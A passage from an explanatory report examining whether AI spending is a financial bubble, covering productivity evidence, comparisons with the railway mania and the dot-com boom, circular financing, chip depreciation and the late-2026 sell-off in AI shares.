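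Others suspected self-interest. The report recommends AI agents that learn and remember, names NANDA among the frameworks that will determine which suppliers succeed, and warns that companies have little time left to choose. According to Wiblin, all four authors were developing or selling such technology, and the report did not disclose the conflict. His criticism is only partly fair, because the cover names NANDA and the appendix explains what it builds, though the report does not mention the authors' outside jobs. The only reviewer it lists is Chari, one of the authors. Kahn saw no sign that NANDA had skewed the results, but he thought readers should know about the incentive.

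Challapally explained the findings to Estrada before the criticism began. Later that year, Raskar and Chari did not answer written questions about the study. In December 2025 Kimberly Allen, MIT's head of media relations, described it as "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work".

### The fall in technology shares

On Tuesday, August 19, 2025, the day after Estrada's article, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 1.4 percent, its biggest one-day drop in three weeks, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia lost 3.5 percent, Oracle 5.9 percent and the data analysis company Palantir 9.4 percent. Nearly 70 percent of S&P 500 companies rose that day, according to UBS's *What tech pressure says about the AI trade*, so investors were moving out of AI shares rather than the stock market as a whole. On Wednesday Nvidia fell by as much as another 3.9 percent but closed only 0.1 percent lower, the Marshall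 Independent (2025) reported.

Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, wrote that the MIT report seemed to have set off the selling "in part" and that Altman's remark about overexcited investors might have made it worse. The timing doesn't fit either explanation well. Altman's remark had been public since the previous week, and Raynovich recalls the 95 percent figure being all over LinkedIn that weekend, so investors had all of Monday to react to both.

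High share prices probably mattered more, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) suggested at the time. Nvidia had gained 35.5 percent since January, and Palantir had more than doubled. Technology shares overall had risen more than 50 percent from their April low and cost about 30 times expected earnings, according to the Oman Observer. Kahn also notes that the market had ignored a 2023 finding by the consulting firm Capgemini that 88 percent of AI pilots never reached production. He thought investors in August 2025 were looking for a reason to sell. The MIT report may have given them one, but no evidence shows how much of the fall it caused.

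### What companies and statistics showed in 2026

In March 2026 the Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker still found no "meaningful relationship between productivity and AI adoption" across the economy. But companies that had measured AI's effect on particular tasks reported a median productivity gain of around 30 percent, mainly in customer support and software development. *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that managers at 70 percent of S&P 500 companies had discussed AI on their latest earnings calls, but only 10 percent had quantified its effect in a specific use, and only 1 percent had quantified its effect on earnings.

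The 30 percent therefore comes from a small group that chose to publish figures, and companies with disappointing results had less reason to do so. It also measures work done, not profit. The 1 percent shouldn't be misread as the "95 percent" was, because a company can profit from AI without telling investors how much. Still, a survey of finance chiefs reported by Fortune (2026) suggests that discretion wasn't the only reason companies didn't publish figures, since many of the finance chiefs acknowledged that the productivity gains they had measured fell short of what they had expected.

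A large gain on some tasks can coexist with no visible effect on the economy if few people use AI heavily. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, compare several surveys of its use:

- The US Census Bureau, with a representative sample of 200,000 firms, found that about 17 percent used AI in March 2026.
- The consulting firm McKinsey reported 88 percent in November 2025, but its sample was not representative and leaned heavily toward large corporations.
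- Gallup found that half of US workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily.

Most firms in the Census sample are small, which probably explains much of the gap with McKinsey's figures. More than two-thirds of firms that have adopted AI use it for only a few business functions, according to Oxford Economics' *US AI tracker* (2026).

If the 13 percent who used AI daily became 30 percent more productive in a quarter of their work, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 1 percent. Spread over three years, that is a third of a percentage point a year, which other changes could easily hide. For example, *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, reports that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from less productive sectors such as farming and construction,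 which raises average output per hour.

US productivity, measured as output per hour, has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s, according to the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). Over a decade, the difference would make GDP per person 7 percent higher. Syverson doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, because investment in it was still small at the time, but AI could be contributing now.

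Syverson also compared sectors. Those where more companies used AI in 2025 had generally increased their contribution to productivity growth more, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. The correlation more than doubles without retail, which uses little AI but had done very well, though Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector is risky. Even a clear correlation wouldn't show whether AI had made these sectors more productive or whether sectors that were already improving had adopted it sooner.

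### The argument that the gains come later

Defenders explain the weak results by arguing that a major technology pays off only after companies have reorganized their work around it. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. To use AI well, a company has to train its staff and redesign its procedures. This work creates an asset, as constructing an office building would. Statisticians would count the building as output, but they usually record only the cost of developing better procedures, so productivity initially looks lower than it is. Later, the new procedures help produce more goods and services, and because statisticians don't count them as an input, productivity looks higher than it is.

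Company accounts have much the same problem, since most spending on training and reorganization reduces profit immediately. A company in the middle of a successful overhaul could therefore have looked like a failure six months after its pilot.

Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs compared industries to measure how long computers took to raise productivity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports that computing slightly reduced productivity growth for four years and produced statistically significant gains only after eight. The effect peaked in the twelfth year, at about 0.6 percentage points. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 corresponds to the arrival of the personal computer in 1981, the gains from AI would become clear around 2030 and peak around 2034.

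Peng's data also give the defenders reason for caution. During the computer boom, each dollar spent on hardware needed at least $1.70 of other investment, in software, data systems and reorganization. The industries that gained the most were those that invested most in redesigning work, not the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware. Spending on AI hardware is now rising faster than spending on computer hardware did then, while spending on reorganization seems to be growing more slowly than in the 1990s.

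A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies about $280 billion of reorganization and similar spending on AI in 2026. At Peng's ratio, the $720–740 billion that the four largest builders plan to spend this year would require more than $1.2 trillion of such spending. The comparison is rough, because the builders also serve consumers and foreign customers and their totals include more than AI. In the computer era, too, the reorganization came about a decade after the hardware. But if the ratio is roughly right, companies have yet to do most of the work needed to make AI profitable.

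Some employees may slow AI adoption. In an April 2026 survey of 2,400 office workers by the AI company Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, 29 percent admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. Both firms have a commercial interest in AI adoption, so the figure deserves some caution.

The J-curve argument is hard to test because poor productivity figures fit it just as well as they fit a technology that will never pay off. Syverson says the period of understatement can last well over a decade, so defenders can make the argument for years before poor figures count against it. A better test is whether the companies that have reorganized most thoroughly pull ahead of competitors using the same models, as some industries pulled ahead of others with computers.

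The companies selling AI can't wait until 2030 for their customers' money, because many of their computing bills are due well before then. So far businesses have kept buying, as Anthropic's growth shows, which suggests they expect AI to be worth the price. But some may be paying mainly because they fear falling behind, and that kind of spending is easier to cut when budgets tighten.

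## How far the railway and dot-com comparisons hold

Investors have previously paid for huge networks well ahead of demand, most famously in the British railway mania of the 1840s and the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Both technologies worked, and much of what the companies built is still useful, but many of the investors lost money.

### What happened to the earlier builders

Britain's first railways were profitable. By the mid-1840s the best paid dividends of about 10 percent a year, and investors rushed to finance more lines. Buyers of new railway shares paid a small deposit and owed the rest in installments during construction. The network grew from about 2,200 miles in 1844 to about 6,000 in 1850, but many new lines competed for the same traffic, and by 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their 1845 value. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies the history of bubbles,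 argues in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that investors could have foreseen this, because reliable figures available at the time showed that traffic would be too low to produce the profits they expected.

The dot-com boom was a boom in both internet companies and the fiber-optic cables that carried their traffic. Telecom companies laid far too much cable, partly because they believed internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. It was doubling about once a year, as Odlyzko and a colleague at AT&T showed in 1998. WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, went bankrupt in 2002. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond on the "flood of bankruptcies" that followed the boom. Demand eventually caught up and the networks were used, but many of the companies that built them had failed by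 then.

The Nasdaq fell 78 percent from its 2000 peak and did not regain that level until 2015, according to Newman (2026) in *Rick on CNN*. The broader S&P 500 fell 49 percent and recovered by 2007.

### Size of the investment

In 1847 British railway companies spent nearly 7 percent of the country's GDP on construction. US telecom investment peaked at roughly 1 percent of GDP in 2000. The four largest AI builders plan capital spending equal to between 2 and 2.5 percent of US GDP for 2026, though some of it is for warehouses and for data centers abroad.

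Defenders can point out that this is far below the railway peak, and Goldman's Eric Sheridan found in 2024 that technology spending relative to revenue was in line with earlier booms. But the telecom boom was even smaller, and it ruined many of its builders. AI spending is also growing fast. Croucher cites forecasts, used by the European Central Bank (ECB), that the biggest US technology companies could spend a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

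The most dramatic comparison comes from the analyst Julien Garran in Morningstar's *The AI bubble is 17 times the size of the dot-com frenzy* (October 2025). Garran tried to estimate all the capital that low interest rates had misdirected, including money in housing and venture capital, so the figure does not mean that companies have spent 17 times as much on AI as they did on the internet. He also argued that language models had already reached the limits of scaling, but their progress since then has proved him wrong.

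### Profits and prices

Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, says in the college's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble* that most AI shares, like most dot-com shares, cost more than any plausible income could justify. Newman disagrees, because the Nasdaq traded at about 28 times earnings in November 2026 and the hyperscalers are very profitable. In March 2000 Cisco, which made the internet's networking equipment and was briefly the world's most valuable company, traded at well over 100 times earnings.

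Under the textbook formula for a fair price, when investors require a return of 8 percent a year, a price of 28 times earnings is fair only if earnings grow by 4.4 percent a year indefinitely. A price of 100 times earnings would be fair only with growth of 7 percent, which is much harder to believe of a company that is already enormous.

So AI shares are much cheaper than dot-com shares were, provided that the earnings last. They may not, because a large part of the profit comes from the building boom itself. If the hyperscalers bought fewer chips, Nvidia's earnings would fall, and its shares would turn out to have been more expensive than they looked. The railways are a warning, since their established lines were profitable too, but the new lines disappointed. The figure of 28 also excludes OpenAI, which has no listed shares and loses money.

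Some economists instead look for bubbles in how prices behave. In *From Innovation to Speculation*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2026) found clear statistical signs of a bubble in most of the "Magnificent Seven", the largest US technology companies, and especially in Nvidia.

Investors who correctly judge that shares are expensive still can't reliably tell when they will fall. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* compared the ratio of share prices to ten-year average earnings with later returns. High ratios usually preceded weak returns over the next decade but had no correlation with returns over the next year. According to The Economist, the investors Ray Dalio and Peter Lynch warned of a bubble in 1995, but the Nasdaq then rose by nearly 1,100 percent before it peaked. Even after the crash, it was more than twice as high as when they gave their warning. George Soros's main hedge fund bet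 against internet shares too early and had lost $700 million by 1999.

### Where the money comes from

The defenders' longtime best argument, that hyperscalers paid for their data centers out of profits while telecom companies had relied on borrowed money, has become much weaker. Croucher reports the ECB's finding that free cash flow turned negative in 2026 at most US hyperscalers. They increasingly borrow to fill the gap, and keep some of the debt off their balance sheets. According to Asia Business Daily's *ECB*, the ECB had already warned in May that more of the money was coming from private credit (loans from investment funds and other non-bank lenders).

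Circular financing makes the picture harder to read. A typical arrangement might work like this:

1. A chip maker invests $10 billion in a model company.
2. The model company promises to rent $30 billion of computing power from a data center operator over several years.
3. The operator borrows against that promise and buys chips from the chip maker.
4. The chip maker reports higher sales, its share price rises, and it can afford to invest in more customers.

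When a chip maker invests in a model company that buys its chips, the chip maker's sales no longer measure outside demand, because some of the money was its own. The arrangement isn't fraudulent, and everyone gets their money back if the model company finds enough paying users.

Telecom suppliers similarly lent customers money to buy their equipment. Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, agreed to lend a young carrier called Winstar up to $2 billion, largely to buy and install Lucent's equipment. When Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, Lucent lost a customer and much of the money it had lent.

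In October 2026 two officials of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported on a review of 14 circular deals made since 2023. The deals provided about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, and the recipients promised $1.4 trillion of future business in return (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). That is 68 cents of financing for every dollar of promised sales. The promises run for years, so their total can't be compared directly with a single year's capex.

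Buying a stake in a customer is safer than lending to it, as defenders say, because a struggling company doesn't have to repay its shareholders. But the 14 deals involved more than twice as much debt as equity. Trouble at one important company could spread, according to Vamvakidis and Wu. Its suppliers would expect less revenue, the stakes in it would lose value, and the debt would become riskier.

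The defenders' better reply is that the model companies have paying customers of their own. Businesses provided most of Anthropic's nearly $17 billion in third-quarter revenue, and Winstar never had sales close to that. Nvidia, which has invested in its customers and backed loans for their data centers, now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support, according to Croucher.

### Track, fiber and chips

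A maintained railway line lasts for generations, and trains still run on many routes from the 1840s. Fiber can sit unused in the ground for a decade or more and still be useful when customers arrive. AI chips become outdated much sooner because each new generation does more work for the same electricity. If demand arrives five years late, the chips bought in 2026 will be close to worthless.

The hyperscalers generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued that two or three years would be more realistic. The difference has a large effect on reported profits. A company that buys $90 billion of chips records an annual expense of $15 billion if it spreads the cost over six years, and $30 billion if it spreads it over three.

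Defenders reply that companies can move older chips to simpler work when new ones arrive. The shortage of computing power in 2026 supports this argument, since Anthropic was paying far more for capacity at short notice than under long contracts. But a shortage keeps old chips valuable only while it lasts. Buildings, power lines and grid connections will outlast several generations of chips, though a data center far from any city would have few other uses.

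Chips have short lives, so a glut of them would shrink as they aged, whereas unused fiber held down prices for years after the telecom crash. A slump in AI building could therefore end sooner, which would help the builders, but it would leave less behind for others to use.

A better technology can replace even durable assets. Railways soon displaced the canals that Britain and the United States built in the early 19th century, and EconoFact suggests that newer technology could do the same to today's language models. If so, the data centers might still be useful, but companies would not recover the billions they had spent training the models.

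### What patient investors earned

Technology booms look better for investors over the long run. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn't equate with bubbles* (2026) summarizes a yearbook of market returns since 1900 by Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, produced with the bank UBS. Railroads shrank from 63 percent of the US stock market in 1900 to 1 percent today, yet their shares beat the market over those 126 years. Technology shares returned 14.1 percent a year over the past 29 years, against 10 percent for the whole market. At those rates, a dollar grows over that period to $46 in technology and $16 in the market. Even investors who bought technology shares in March 2000, at the peak of the dot-com boom, have since beaten the market.

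These figures are good evidence that an industry can shrink in importance, or go through a crash, and still reward its shareholders, but they are less useful for judging a boom while it is happening. The railroad figures start in 1900, half a century after the British mania and shortly after a depression in which companies owning about a quarter of American track went bankrupt, so they leave out the investors who had lost the most. The technology figures end in 2025, when AI had pushed share prices very high. To earn that return, an investor who bought in 2000 had to own the whole sector, including the companies that later succeeded, and keep holding it through a fall of more than three-quarters.

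### The study that put the odds at 97 percent

In November 2026, economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge tried to measure AI's resemblance to past bubbles. *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026) reported a 97 percent probability that AI was in a financial bubble.

Researchers used language models to read nearly 796,000 articles from The Economist. About 468,000 discussed financial markets in some depth, and the language models scored each of these for signs of speculation (Wilkins, 2026, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*). The researchers compared the results with 22 past bubbles in ten countries, including the railway mania, and fed the scores into three statistical models.

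Only one of the three models produced the 97 percent estimate for September 2026. The other two gave about 40 percent, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026). That is still far above the historical average, but the wide gap means the result depends heavily on the choice of model. None of these figures is the probability of a crash in the near future.

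Financial journalists also raise many false alarms. On average, their articles implied a 20 percent chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed 5.7 percent of the time, according to CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026). The researchers therefore looked for moments when the press was more worried than usual. Their index gave a correct signal in 74 percent of bubble periods and reduced the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's one-year return by 11 percent, a real but small improvement.

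The archive of articles ends in 2013, so the researchers had to extend the index to reach 2026. Their estimate is for September, before AI shares fell sharply, but they published it after the fall, so nobody could have acted on it in time. Owen Lamont, a finance scholar who had previously seen no AI bubble, recently raised his own estimate to 70 percent.

### The fall in AI shares

The S&P 500 reached its record on October 6, 2026. By November 20, it had fallen 11.6 percent, the Nasdaq 17.9 percent and Nvidia 47.5 percent, according to Bomey (2026) in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. The worst losses came in the final week, when Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* that the S&P 500 fell 3.7 percent on the last day.

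Investors had several reasons to sell besides doubts about AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a personal scandal, though the board reinstated him on November 23. Candidates who wanted to slow data center construction had done well in the midterm elections. The US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, and ten-year government bonds yielded about 5 percent. Higher rates can lower share prices sharply even if expected earnings don't change. In the textbook formula, with earnings growing at 5 percent, a rise in the required return from 8 to 9 percent lowers the fair price by a quarter.

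Wall Street Journal columnist James Mackintosh compared the fall in AI stocks with the first year of the dot-com crash in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (2026), using technology companies that went through both. Kommersant's *WSJ увидела сходство распродаж акций ИИ с крахом доткомов* (2026) summarizes his argument.

| Fall from the year's high | 2000, to the end of the year | 2026, to November 20 |
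| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
| S&P 500 | almost 15% | 12% |

The seven companies fell by an average of 52 percent in 2000 and 51 percent in 2026. All seven survived the dot-com crash, so the comparison leaves out the worst losers of 2000, which no longer exist. The market was also still far from its low at the end of 2000. A recession in 2001 brought a second wave of selling that spread beyond technology. Mackintosh notes that the American economy has held up so far this time and that the selling has mostly affected AI-related companies.

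Nvidia's strong sales offer only limited reassurance. Its latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, but its shares still fell. Cisco's revenue was also growing by more than 50% in late 2000, after its shares had already lost much of their value, and its orders collapsed a few months later.

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, during the sell-off, at $83 each. It raised about $81 billion, the most of any stock market listing so far. The price closed 17 percent higher on the first day, according to Lichtenberg's *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic's record IPO* (2026). Newman puts the company's value when it listed at nearly $1.3 trillion, about 19 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The price dropped 9.1 percent on the second day and was below $83 within a week. On November 30 it jumped nearly 16 percent, according to Xinhua's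 *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

Professional forecasters disagreed about where share prices were headed. Lichtenberg reports that the research firm Capital Economics thought the falls in AI shares had "further to run", while Goldman Sachs still expected the S&P 500 to reach 8,700. The index closed at 7,297 on December 4, almost unchanged from a week before, and would have to rise 19 percent to reach Goldman's target.

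That day, investors learned that OpenAI's revenue was behind its internal targets, and Nvidia fell 7.8 percent after a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts. Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI, dropped to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that an hour before the close, CoreWeave was down 12 percent, but more stocks in the S&P 500 had risen than fallen.
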